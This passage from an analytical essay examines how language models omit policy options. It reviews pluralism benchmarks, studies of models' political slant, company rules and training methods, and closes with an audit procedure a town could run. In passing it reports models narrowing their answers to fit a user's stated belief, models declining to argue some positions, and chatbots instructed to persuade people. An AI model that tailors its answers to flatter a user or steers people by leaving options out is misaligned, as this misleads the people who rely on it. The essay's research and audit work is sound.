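Suppose the writer of the reference list for the flooded town includes the sea wall, raising the houses and no new spending, but forgets buyouts. A model that names all four policies scores 1 for coverage and 0.75 for validity. A model that omits buyouts scores 1 on both. The test therefore ranks the narrower answer higher, and training a model to do well on the test would teach it to leave buyouts out.

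Splitting one option into several can also slant the test. If the list has five kinds of sea wall along with buyouts, raising the houses and no new spending, an answer that names only the five walls has a coverage of 0.63. An answer that names one wall and the three other policies has a coverage of 0.5, although it gives the council a much wider choice.

Whoever writes the reference list therefore has the same power as an adviser who writes the option list. Wu and Bodhwani warn that the result depends on who proposed the viewpoints on the list, who judged them relevant or defensible, and how the researchers handled disagreement among those judges. A company that wrote its own reference list and advertised its model's high coverage as proof of balance should face the same questions that Pielke asked about the Hubble panel.

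Researchers have mostly tried to avoid this problem by taking the list from people who did not help design the test, such as survey participants, members of the public who comment on new regulations, and Reddit users.

### Whether people recognise their own view

Many of these tests take their goal from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), which proposed that a model could be "Overton-pluralistic", meaning that its answer sets out the whole range of reasonable responses to a question. The name refers to the Overton window, the range of ideas that a society finds acceptable at a given time. The paper acknowledged that the window might be hard to define.

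*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lets the public define the range of views that an answer should cover. Its test, OvertonBench, has 60 questions on which people disagree about values, 15 of them on prominent political issues such as healthcare and climate policy. The study recruited 1,208 Americans who matched the population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. For each of three questions, participants wrote a short statement of their own view, rated eight models' answers, and voted to agree or disagree with at least ten statements by other participants.

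The researchers grouped participants who agreed and disagreed with mostly the same statements, and counted each group as one viewpoint. Participants answered the question "To what extent is your perspective represented in this response?" on a scale from 1 to 5. A viewpoint counted as represented if its group's average rating was at least 4 ("mostly represented"). The model's score is its coverage of these viewpoints, averaged over all the questions.

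One question asked whether the government should tighten gun control or protect broad gun rights, and the votes produced six viewpoints. An answer that represented only the people who wanted stricter laws and those with a mixed position would have a coverage of 2/6, or 0.33. Those two groups made up about 66 percent of the participants, so the answer would get 0.66 on a second version of the score that weights each viewpoint by how many people hold it.

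The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41 out of 1, with DeepSeek V3 highest. An answer that represented exactly one viewpoint per question would have scored 0.169, which implies that a typical question had about six viewpoints, of which the models represented a little over two. On the 15 political questions alone, scores ranged from 0.22 to 0.36.

When the researchers counted a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models' answers represented it, coverage rose to 0.69. A person who asked all eight models and read every answer would still have missed nearly a third of the viewpoints.

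The models didn't simply serve the majority either. Satisfying only the largest group on each question would give a weighted score of 0.524, and seven of the eight models scored lower. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people in a large group may disagree about whether an answer represents them, which makes an average of 4 harder to reach.

These scores don't directly measure missing options. An answer can mention a view in one grudging sentence, and the people who hold it may rate the answer 2, so the low scores include both views that the model omitted and views that it treated badly. A viewpoint is also broader than an option. "Make gun laws stricter" could mean licences, background checks or a ban on certain weapons, and an answer could satisfy the people who hold that view without naming the law they would choose.

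The results for the smallest groups also rest on very few people. About 60 people rated the answers to each question, and about 5 percent of participants held the mixed position on guns, so that group had roughly three people per question. One person's ratings may therefore decide whether a model counts as representing a rare view. But other research also suggests that models neglect rare views. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and three smaller open models on subjective tasks. Some came close to covering everything that people mention, but they didn't mention the rarer things often enough.

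### A neutral answer can cover very little

Companies often aim for political neutrality, which Poole-Dayan and colleagues argue differs from coverage. A model can seem neutral by giving one centrist answer that leaves out all other positions. It can also treat matching requests from the left and the right alike but omit the same option both times. An answer that sets out four positions at length, however, may strike readers as biased because it contains arguments they dislike.

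To test this, the researchers compared their scores with those from Model Slant, an earlier dataset in which people judged which of two answers leaned towards Republicans or Democrats. Seven models and 15 questions appeared in both. Models with higher coverage tended to be judged more slanted, with a correlation of 0.41. OpenAI's o4-mini had by far the highest coverage of the seven, but it was rated the second most slanted of all the models in Model Slant.

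With only seven models, chance alone would produce a correlation that strong more than a third of the time, so the comparison doesn't show that companies have to choose between neutrality and coverage. It does show that a good score on one is no evidence of a good score on the other. When Meta released Llama 4, it said the model gave answers with a strong political lean half as often as its predecessor, Llama 3.3, but Llama 3.3 had higher coverage on both political and other questions.

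For the flooded town, a model could describe the sea wall and raising the houses fairly and at equal length, and still leave out buyouts.

### When a model marks the answers

Paying more than a thousand people to rate every new model is slow and expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tried using another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to predict the ratings. It predicted each rating from the participant's written view and their ratings of other answers to the same question. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.66 points on the five-point scale, only slightly better than the 0.70 from simply averaging the person's other ratings.

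The researchers report a rank correlation of 0.88 between human and predicted scores, but they calculated it by replacing the human ratings of one model at a time and keeping the real ratings of the other seven. Ranking all eight predicted scores against the eight human scores gives a correlation of only about 0.26. The judge put Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, with 0.33, while people had put it seventh, with 0.23. The eight scores are so close together that small errors can reorder them, but the order matters to buyers who want to know which model leaves out least.

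In *PERSPECTRA*, Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) asked models to identify the viewpoints in a set of arguments. The models overestimated the number of viewpoints and misread concessions. Any such judge could make the same mistakes, for example by reading "a wall has its merits, but the town can't afford one" as a case for the wall and crediting the answer with a view that it rejects.

This matters most for newer models, because researchers have often scored them without human raters. Poole-Dayan and colleagues scored GPT-5.1, Grok-4 and Gemini 3 Pro with the automated judge only. The eight models that people rated are all older.

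### Comments on proposed federal rules

American regulation offers a reference list drawn from real policy disputes. Before a US federal agency adopts a rule, it usually has to publish a proposal, invite public comment and answer the significant comments. Companies, unions, charities, law firms and individuals all write in. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments from 2016 to 2026. Among the comments they matched to a provision that an agency had changed, the final rule took wording directly from 11 percent.

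DOCKETBench, which was built from this collection, uses 558 dockets (a docket is the file on one proposed rule) and about 43,000 separate claims that people made about them. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and two of Meta's Llama models wrote comments on each proposal. Another model then judged which of these comments made the same points as people had.

Coverage, the share of human claims that also appeared in a model's comments, was 27 to 40 percent. Validity, the share of a model's claims that matched a human one, was 18 to 30 percent. Both measures here count claims rather than options.

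The models copied the style of public comments much better than the content, and the positions in their text differed from the commenters' positions. The table compares GPT-5-mini's claims with those people made.

| Share of claims that | GPT-5-mini | Human commenters |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for changes to the proposal | 85.9% | 43.8% |
| Oppose the proposal | 5.1% | 30.4% |
| Argue from procedure | 60.3% | 15.7% |
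| Argue from values | 4.5% | 26.6% |
| Argue from experience | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Opposing a proposal means asking the agency to keep things as they are, which is also an option. In the flooded town, a model with these habits would respond to a plan for a sea wall by suggesting a different height or a longer consultation, and would rarely advise the council not to build it. The falling share of arguments based on values also matters, because a council that reads mostly about procedure may not notice that it has to decide how much weight to give each value.

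The models also spread their comments evenly. They commented on 78 to 99 percent of a proposal's provisions, whereas people commented on 46 percent and concentrated on a few. A minister who read only the models' comments would find it hard to tell which provision had angered people.

### Agreement with government and labour unions

Spangher and colleagues then took the cases where a model and a real commenter had raised the same point and either agreed or took opposite sides, and calculated the share of agreements for each group of commenters. GPT-5-mini agreed with government commenters 65 percent of the time and with labour unions 48 percent. Llama 3.3 agreed with government 47 percent of the time and with labour unions 26 percent. GPT-5 agreed most with industry, at 68 percent, and least with labour unions, at 61 percent. Four of the five models agreed least with labour unions, and four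 agreed most with government.

These percentages describe only part of what the models wrote. Between 21 and 33 percent of their claims made a point that a person had made, whether for or against. More than half were on the same subject as a human claim but made a different point.

The researchers offer two reasons for the pattern. The models argued both sides of a point 18 percent of the time, which lowers agreement with everyone. They also preferred procedural and economic arguments, which government and industry use heavily. Three-quarters of the labour unions' claims were about safety, compared with only 6 percent of the models' claims.

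Spangher and colleagues write that human commenters agreed with labour unions less than with any other group, though the models agreed with them even less. The human comparison may rest on little data. The table of human agreement includes only groups with at least ten comparisons, and the lowest is advocacy groups, at 71 percent. If the statement is right, labour should be below that, so it was probably left out because it had too few comparisons.

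The gap between labour and the most favoured group was narrower in OpenAI's larger and newer models. GPT-4o-mini agreed with unions 38 percent of the time, GPT-5-mini 48 percent and GPT-5 61 percent. But validity didn't improve across these models, and GPT-5's coverage was slightly lower than GPT-5-mini's. Better models may take fairer positions on the points they raise without raising more of the points that people care about.

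### Asking the model to play a part

One possible remedy is to have the model write as several personas, such as a union member and an industry representative, and pool the results. Spangher and colleagues tried this with seven personas. They also tried giving models relevant facts they had extracted from comments on other rules.

| Model and method | Coverage of human claims | Validity |
|---|---|---|
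| GPT-5-mini, plain | 40.4% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, seven personas | 58.7% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5, plain | 37.8% | 18.1% |
| GPT-5, seven personas | 60.4% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5, with retrieved facts | 28.6% | 24.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, plain | 33.3% | 30.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, seven personas | 45.6% | 32.5% |

Personas raised coverage by 12 to 27 points, but most of the models also wrote three to six times as many claims when they played seven parts, and more claims will match more human ones. Llama 3.3's coverage rose even though it didn't write more. Validity hardly changed.

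The personas also did little to change which groups a model agreed with. For OpenAI's models, pooled agreement with labour moved by a few points at most. A model writing as a union member took a different stance but mostly used the same procedural and economic arguments, and it missed what the union's members were worried about.

Retrieved facts raised GPT-5's validity more than personas did, and Spangher and colleagues conclude that models lack information rather than instructions. Their figures only partly support this, because coverage fell by nine points when the model had the facts, meaning that it made fewer of the points people had made.

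### How close this comes to missing options

DOCKETBench is the closest evidence on whether models leave out policy options, for three reasons. The proposals were real, and many of the commenters had something to lose. The reference list came from thousands of people with opposing interests, not from the researchers. Some of the missing claims, such as "withdraw this rule", are themselves options the agency could have chosen.

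The study by Spangher and colleagues still doesn't test how models list options. They sum up the task as "I am proposing this rule, how should it change?", which assumes that the agency will adopt the rule in some form. US law lets the public submit "data, views, or arguments", which leaves much more room for opposition. The task's wording may explain some of the gap between 5.1 and 30.4 percent, just as the word "affordable" explained the missing sea wall. The researchers think instead that the legal language of a proposal leads a model to write more like lawyers and agency staff, but they didn't test this.

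People also choose whether to comment, and someone who hates a rule has more reason to write than someone who can live with it, so the human comments probably show more opposition than the public as a whole feels. Spangher and colleagues don't claim that the comments were right. A model can also make a useful claim that no person made, but this lowers its validity score as much as a silly claim would.

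The newest model in the test was GPT-5, which the researchers ran on a low reasoning setting. Companies have released stronger models since, and a model that reasons longer or can search the web might do better. The trend within the test doesn't clearly show whether such models would.

### Asking for the best climate solution

In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) asked 29 models to describe, in one sentence, the best or most promising approach to a climate problem. They worded the request in 64 ways and sent each version to each model 50 times, which gave 92,800 answers. They then sorted the proposed solutions into 48 topics.

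Researchers compared each finished model with the version that had only learned from text to see which solutions gained or lost prominence. They found that further training changed how well models represented the range of solutions, and that a model specialised in answering climate questions could help preserve a wider range.

Because each answer gives one solution, the test measures variety across many answers, not within one. A model that names solar power in half of its answers and forests in the other half would look varied, but a clerk who asks once would hear about only one of them. The test also compares the model with an earlier version of itself. If a solution hardly appears in the model's training text, it will be missing from both versions, and the test will not detect a loss. For this reason, Peter and colleagues argue that their method probably understates how much models narrow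 the range compared with human opinion.

The test included cheap, fast commercial models, among them GPT-5-Nano, Claude Haiku, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4. The researchers left out the best models because sending thousands of requests to each would have cost too much.

### When the clerk mentions what the council wants

A clerk will often tell the model more than the bare question. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a user reveals an opinion. Their test, PluralEval, uses about 1,200 Reddit threads in which people disagreed. They split the comments into separate, non-overlapping claims and checked how many of those claims a model's answer to the same question covered.

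The models covered fewer of the claims when the question included the user's belief. They wrote their own answers instead of picking from fixed options, so the finding is directly relevant to what they leave out. If the same holds for policy, a clerk who writes "the council favours a sea wall, but what else could we do?" may get a shorter list of alternatives than one who asks how to protect the town. The council would then read a list that seems to confirm its preference.

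Reddit threads are a skewed reference list. A peer reviewer pointed out that the site's users are disproportionately male, and that the test mostly gives a view held by a few commenters the same weight as one held by many. Mundada and colleagues accepted the first point and agreed to describe their results as specific to the site. Reviewers also doubted whether the automatic matching of claims was reliable. The researchers replied that they had since checked it with people and their findings held up. The skew matters less for the effect of revealing an opinion, because the researchers compared answers to the same threads with and without the opinion, and an unbalanced list would lower both scores.

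### Positions that a model won't argue

A clerk who suspects something is missing can ask the model for it, so it matters whether the model can supply it. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025) tested this for political positions in *POW*. They used the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places people on two scales, from economic left to right and from authoritarian to libertarian. They told each of 27 models to play eight extreme political characters in turn, such as an authoritarian on the economic left, and to write a short essay on every statement. GPT-3.5 Turbo then rated which side each essay took.

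A model's Overton window was the area between the most extreme positions it reached. Claude 2.1's window covered 0.3 percent of the space, DeepSeek-R1's 1.3 percent, GPT-5-mini's 62.5 percent and Gemini 2.0 Flash's 67.5 percent. Eight models covered more than half. Most models rarely argued for strongly authoritarian positions, or for economically right-wing and socially liberal ones, even when instructed to.

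Azzopardi and Moshfeghi describe the models as "unwilling or unable" to argue these positions, but their test can't distinguish between the two. A company's rules may forbid an argument, or the model may not know how people who hold the position would make it. The researchers also took only one sample per essay for most models. They measured which side an essay took, not how good it was, so a model with a wide window might still write a weak case for the authoritarian side.

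Later models from several companies had wider windows, but they also tended to start further to the left. Without a character to play, GPT-5-mini wrote essays that placed it at −6.2 on the economic scale and −6.3 on the social one, well into the left-libertarian quarter. It could argue for most other positions, but only if a user knew to ask. DeepSeek-R1 started near the centre, which might reassure someone checking for bias, but it stayed close to the centre whatever character it played. A clerk who asked it to put the other side's case would probably have got much the same answer.

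## Checks on a narrowed list

A clerk who can't get a model to make the other side's case can still ask someone who believes it. Governments used such checks on human advisers long before language models existed. The table shows which forms of narrowing each check can catch. A loaded question is worded so that only some options qualify, as with the word "affordable" in the flooded town.

| Check | Omission | Loaded question | Arranged list | Hidden ranking |
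|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival advisers | If the option has a backer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mixed committee | If a member knows the option | Only if members may question their brief | Partly | Partly |
| Long list, then shortlist | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Published record of rejected options | If somebody considered the option | No | Partly | No |
| Ranking under several weights | No | No | No | Yes |

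### Rival advisers

In 1972 the American political scientist Alexander George proposed a system for making foreign policy called multiple advocacy. Advisers who disagree argue for their options in front of the president, and a custodian keeps the contest fair by giving the weaker side more staff or information and finding someone to argue for an option that nobody in the room supports. George thought the system would work only if the advisers had roughly equal resources, the president took part and there was enough time for debate.

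Rival advisers can catch every form of narrowing because each wants to expose the others' tricks. A supporter of the sea wall will object to the word "affordable", point out that the timber posts are a decoy, and ask who chose the weights. The custodian matters most when an option has no backer. For example, if nobody lobbies for the families who would gladly sell their homes, the custodian can tell an official to prepare the case for buyouts.

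The 2009 review of the war in Afghanistan offers some evidence. The plan for 20,000 troops that Woodward describes got a hearing, but it had the vice president's support, which few neglected options have. A custodian could have given the plan a hearing without that support. But this is a single case, and nobody can know whether the extra option led to a better decision. The review was also slow. Almost ten weeks passed between McChrystal's presentation of his three options and Obama's announcement, and the president's war council met at least eight times. A town council can't spend that long on a flood plan, but it could give two rival advisers half an hour each.

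The system also depends on the custodian not favouring any option. As national security adviser, Kissinger was the obvious choice for custodian, but he was competing with the departments for Nixon's attention. A custodian who wants a particular result can set the agenda by deciding who speaks and for how long.

### Mixed committees

A committee whose members have different training can catch an omission that a single expert would miss. How much it catches depends on its rule for adding an option. Suppose the flooded town has a committee of five, and each member has an independent 30 percent chance of thinking of buyouts. If any member can add an option, buyouts reach the list 83 percent of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). If at least four members must propose an option, buyouts reach the list 3 percent of the time.

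The 83 percent figure is too high, because people who trained together tend to overlook the same things. But the evidence supports the same conclusion. Leaders in the Indiana experiment did worse when more advisers had to agree, and Woolhouse complained that SAGE's consensus gave ministers too few options. Whitty feared that a wider membership would make SAGE impossibly large. Letting any member add an option avoids that problem, since it adds only a few lines to the report.

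Pielke argues in *An introduction to The Honest Broker Framework* that experts become advocates by default, so governments have to set up and support bodies that broker options. He also thinks the most authoritative scientific bodies sometimes slip into advocacy and risk losing their legitimacy.

### From a long list to a shortlist

The UK Treasury's Green Book requires officials to draw up a long list of options before recommending anything. In the 2022 edition, officials first state their objectives, then consider choices under five headings: how much to cover, which solution to use, who will deliver it, when, and who will pay. They test the choices against criteria such as value for money, affordability and feasibility, and keep a few options for a full comparison of costs and benefits.

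Deciding one heading at a time saves a lot of work, because three choices under each of the five headings make 243 possible plans but only 15 choices to judge. However, the order then matters, as it does when a council votes in stages. If the town's officials first decide to cover only the lowest streets, they rule out a wall around the whole town before anyone discusses solutions.

The 2022 shortlist had to include continuing as before, doing the minimum that would meet the objectives, the officials' preferred way forward, and more and less ambitious versions of that preferred option. These requirements stop an adviser from offering a single proposal, but they also place the officials' favourite between a larger and a smaller version of itself, which is close to the list Kissinger described.

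The long list doesn't correct a loaded question, because officials set the objectives before they draw up the list. If the objective is to keep residents in their homes, officials can follow every later step honestly and still never consider buyouts.

### A record of rejected options

Advisers can publish the options they rejected, with a reason for each. This would have helped the council that received one policy from each of two departments and could learn about the wall only by asking.

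American court cases show that such a record makes an omission easier to challenge, but somebody still has to bring the challenge and win it. The FAA's impact statement for Toledo mentioned other airports, so Judge Buckley could ask about Fort Wayne, though the residents lost on that point. In Marion, the Army Corps of Engineers never wrote down its key assumption, and a judge had to infer it.

For a council, documenting the rejected options might take a page for each. The work increases steeply if opponents can sue over every page, and advisers who expect a lawsuit have a reason to write defensively. The record also can't include an option that nobody thought of. If it lists the places the adviser looked, such as other towns' flood plans, a reader can at least notice gaps in the search, for example that all the towns were inland.

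### Rankings under several weights

An adviser can avoid choosing the council's weights by showing how the winner changes with the weights. In the flooded town, if safety gets a weight of *s* and the other two criteria share the rest equally, the totals are 5 + 4*s* for the wall, 2.5 + 7.5*s* for buyouts, 7 − *s* for raising houses and 8.5 − 7.5*s* for no new spending.

| Weight on safety | Winner |
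|---|---|
| Below 0.23 | No new spending |
| 0.23 to 0.40 | Raising houses |
| 0.40 to 0.71 | Sea wall |
| Above 0.71 | Buying out homes |

A councillor can read this table in a minute, and producing it takes the adviser almost no extra work once the scores exist. The council then has to decide how much safety matters, which is what it should be debating.

A stealth advocate can still rig this check. If all the weight that doesn't go to safety goes to keeping residents in place, the wall ranks first at every safety weight below 0.89. An adviser who wanted the wall could truthfully report that it came first under almost any weight on safety, without mentioning that cost had been given no weight. The council should choose which weights to vary, or see the results for several combinations. The check also covers only the listed policies, so a table that omits buyouts looks just as open.

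The US Department of Energy's choice of nuclear waste sites is some evidence that open rankings work, since investigators could see that the choice didn't follow the ranking. But they criticised the choice only after the department had made it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

The companies that make language models also publish rules about contested questions. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. The October version (OpenAI, 2025) ranks instructions by authority. Root rules, which nobody can override, come first. OpenAI's system rules come next, followed by instructions from developers (who build services on the models), instructions from users, and guidelines that the context can override.

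One of the Spec's principles is that users should make their own best decisions, and OpenAI summarises part of it as not steering users with an agenda. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, the Spec forbids models from steering users by stressing some key perspectives and omitting others. It also forbids developers from presenting a model as neutral while secretly pushing an agenda, which is close to a ban on stealth issue advocacy in Pielke's sense.

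As Maginative reads them, OpenAI's rules cover omitted viewpoints, which are different from omitted options. In Maginative's example, an answer about climate policy should include both economic and environmental arguments. A model could give both kinds of argument for and against a sea wall without mentioning buyouts.

Operators also have considerable freedom. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists "Assume an objective point of view" and a rule about presenting perspectives from across the spectrum of opinion among the user-level rules in an earlier version of the spec. In the October 2025 version, users and developers can explicitly override user-level defaults. If those two rules stayed at that level, a building firm could tell its chatbot to argue for the wall, as long as the chatbot didn't claim to be neutral.

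In August 2026 OpenAI also clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. That could help with loaded questions. If a clerk asks whether to build a wall or raise the houses, a model could treat the assumption that these are the only choices as an unsupported premise and correct it. However, OpenAI describes the Spec as a target and doesn't claim that its models already behave this way.

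Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists the company's rules for Claude on political topics. Claude should avoid unsolicited political opinions, use neutral terms, be accurate and comprehensive, and try to represent several perspectives where there is no factual or moral consensus. It should also be able to make the best case for most viewpoints when a user asks. The requirement to be comprehensive comes closest to a rule about options, but none of the rules covers leaving one out. Operators who build on Claude don't have to follow these standards.

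The companies' tests reflect their rules. Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 political topics, one from each side, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether a model had given both sides similar depth, engagement and evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95, GPT-5 scored 89 and Llama 4 scored 66. Grok 4 acknowledged an opposing view in only 34 percent of its answers. Many of the requests asked for a one-sided essay, so that may be what the user wanted, but it shows that a model can treat both sides equally and still leave opposing views out of most answers.

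OpenAI's test from the same year may come closer to measuring omission. The press report *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* says the test checks for one-sided coverage of a contested topic, among other faults. A grader could still miss that a policy was left out if neither side proposes it.

### Training a model to cover more viewpoints

Rules and instructions can only draw out what a model already tends to write, so some researchers have changed the training. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, rewarded small models for covering more viewpoints. Their data paired descriptions of social situations with at least five reference viewpoints each. The model wrote a list of viewpoints and a summary, and a program matched the list to the reference viewpoints, using each one only once so that five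 versions of one idea couldn't count as five.

An answer could earn up to 1.5 points for coverage, 0.3 for viewpoints that differed from each other and 0.2 for its format. Without the reward for differences, the model padded its answers to raise coverage, and they kept getting longer. Raising that reward to equal the one for coverage lowered the match with the reference list from 54.6 to 43.7 out of 100 on situations with five reference viewpoints.

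The table compares Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with the much larger GPT-5.4. In the rows marked "prompted", the researchers only told the model to give several perspectives.

| Model | Researchers' own test (out of 100) | Adapted OvertonBench (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 39.2 | 0.441 |

The trained model beat GPT-5.4 on the researchers' own test but scored slightly lower on outside questions, 0.428 to 0.441. That gap means little because Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the answers, and automated judges have ranked closely matched models badly on this benchmark. The rise from 0.337 to 0.428 after training is more convincing. The model improved without being told to give several views, which matters for a clerk who wouldn't think to ask for them.

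Any gap in the reference list carries over to the trained model, because the model earns no reward for supplying a viewpoint the list omits. A language model wrote the original viewpoints and people reviewed them, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the list may favour the values of majority groups. The list also consists of values, rights and duties, so a model trained on it might give eight moral considerations about a sea wall without mentioning any alternative to building one. Training on lists of real policies, gathered from rival parties, would be closer to what the town needs.

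### Even treatment of two sides

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, targeted bias that readers can't see in a single answer. They wrote 50 pairs of topics that hold similar places on the left and right of American politics, such as socialism and capitalism, or Obama and Reagan. They gave each model identically worded requests to argue for and against both topics in a pair, and GPT-5.5 graded the answers in two ways.

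To score even framing, the grader checked the two answers in a pair against a list of 38 techniques, including cherry-picking facts and adding caveats for one side only. To score even helpfulness, it judged whether each answer did what the user asked. Both scores are needed because a model that hedges about everything does well on framing and badly on helpfulness, while one that writes whatever propaganda the user wants does the reverse.

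| Model | Even framing | Even helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |

The helpfulness score reflects evenness less than its name suggests, because it averages grades for single answers. If a partly helpful answer counts as half, a model that fully helps the left and refuses the right scores 50 percent, the same as a model that partly helps both.

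Phan and colleagues call their method Political Consistency Training. For each topic used to train framing, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a left-leaning answer and a right-leaning one, then placed the trained model's answers between them on a scale from 1 to 5. Answers at 3 earned the highest reward, but useless answers earned none. The training needed only about 1,000 prompts. Its effect also carried over to Anthropic's paired test, where Qwen3-14B rose from 82 to 98 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 90.

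They also tried Anthropic's published instructions for even-handedness on Claude models. Framing became more even, but helpfulness fell at about the same rate, so the combined score hardly changed. Training did better than instructions, at least on that trade-off.

None of this ensures that a third option appears. Suppose one party in the flooded town wants the wall and the other wants no new spending. The paired test would ask a model to make the case for each. If the two essays were equally good, the model would get full marks on both measures, even though it had covered only two of the town's four policies. The grader would not notice that buyouts were missing, because it looks for differences between the answers and both leave them out.

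Rewarding the middle could make this worse. The middle between a wall and no new spending might be a lower wall, and buyouts don't lie between the two. Phan and colleagues recognise part of the problem, writing that the midpoint on an issue isn't necessarily the consensus. They suggest that developers could aim for the views of a citizens' assembly, a small group of randomly chosen people who deliberate and recommend policy. An assembly would bring buyouts back only if its members could propose options as well as judge them.

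### Warning the reader

An easier approach is to warn readers instead of changing the model. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. Participants gave their opinion on a political question, talked to a chatbot instructed to change it, and then gave their opinion again. Some first read a short warning that a company or user can prompt a model to persuade, and that the model may present information selectively.

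In the first experiment GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy, and in the second Grok 4.5 discussed one of 15 political questions. The chatbots argued against each participant's starting view, or in a random direction if the participant was near the middle. The warning cut the change in opinion by 48 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 37 to 60 percent). It didn't significantly reduce people's trust in AI generally.

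That estimate averages the percentage reductions across topics. On a 100-point scale, unwarned participants moved by 8.4 points on average, and the warning removed about 2.1 of those points, which is closer to a quarter than a half. The 8.4 is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.5 to 16.3, and in the second experiment the general warning by itself narrowly missed statistical significance. The study hasn't yet been peer reviewed. The warning probably helps, but the size of its effect is less clear than the headline figure suggests.

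In the second experiment, some participants also learned which way the chatbot would argue, and this protected them no better than the general warning did. If the same holds for human advisers, a council that knows its adviser prefers raised houses may not correct for that preference any more precisely than a council that is only generally wary.

The warning helps less with an omission than with a slanted argument, which a reader can give less weight. A clerk who distrusts an answer about sea walls still doesn't know that buyouts exist, though the distrust may lead the clerk to ask about other options. The chatbots in these experiments were told to persuade people and didn't list options, so nobody yet knows how often a warning leads people to ask what was left out.

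### An audit that a town could run

Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, recommend that policymakers look for what a model has probably under-represented and fill the gaps from other sources. They also want a named person to answer for each decision that the model contributed to. They don't test this advice, but it fits the evidence on what models leave out, and a town could turn it into a procedure:

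1. Before using a model, ask rival parties, neighbouring towns and the people each policy would affect for their options, and combine these into a reference list.
2. Ask the model an open question, such as how the town could reduce harm from floods, many times in separate conversations.
3. Repeat this with different wording. If a question names options, reverse their order. In some versions, say what the council prefers.
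4. Merge duplicates and record how often each option on the reference list appears.
5. Ask the model what it left out and why, and check each reason.
6. Publish the reference list, the questions, the model's name, the date and the person responsible.

The town needs more repetitions to catch rarer options. If an option appears in a share *p* of the model's answers, the chance that *n* separate answers all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

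| Share of answers that include the option | Answers needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 30% | 9 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

A clerk can manage nine answers in an afternoon. A full audit that collected 59 answers to each of four wordings from each of three models would produce 708 answers. At a minute each, recording the options in them would take a person about 12 hours. Another model could do most of the recording if a person checked a sample.

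Recording how often a model names each option matters more than recording its average coverage. Suppose two models each name four of the five listed options in every answer, so both have a coverage of 0.8. A clerk who asked several times would see all five options from the first model, which omits a different one each time, but would never see buyouts from the second, which always omits them. The audit can also reveal a slant, if the missing options are mostly the strongest rivals of the one the model names most often.

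A town can measure how far the model goes along with its user by comparing the answers it gives when the question mentions the council's preference with those it gives when the question doesn't. In Mundada and colleagues' test, models covered less when the user revealed a belief. A town that finds the same should tell its clerks to leave the council's opinion out of the question.

If the town asks the model why it left out buyouts, the model's explanation will be new text rather than a record of what happened, because the model never chose between buyouts and the other options on a list. The town can still check the explanation by asking whether a supporter of buyouts could verify it and whether the judgement was the council's to make.

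Auditors should also test the service that people use, because questioning the same model directly won't reveal a building firm's hidden instructions. The results go out of date too, since the company may replace the model a month later.

Options that are missing from the reference list too are the hardest to catch. The town can estimate how many there are by having two groups draw up lists separately. Suppose one group names eight options, the other names six, and four appear on both lists. The first group found four of the second group's six options, which suggests that it finds about two-thirds of all the options. Its eight options would then be two-thirds of about 12. Together the groups have named ten, so about two would still be missing.

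Biologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake. It assumes that the groups work independently, but rival parties in one town have read the same newspapers and seen the same floods. If neither party has heard of a harbour gate, and people rarely write about them, the parties and the model may all miss that option, which would make the estimate too low.
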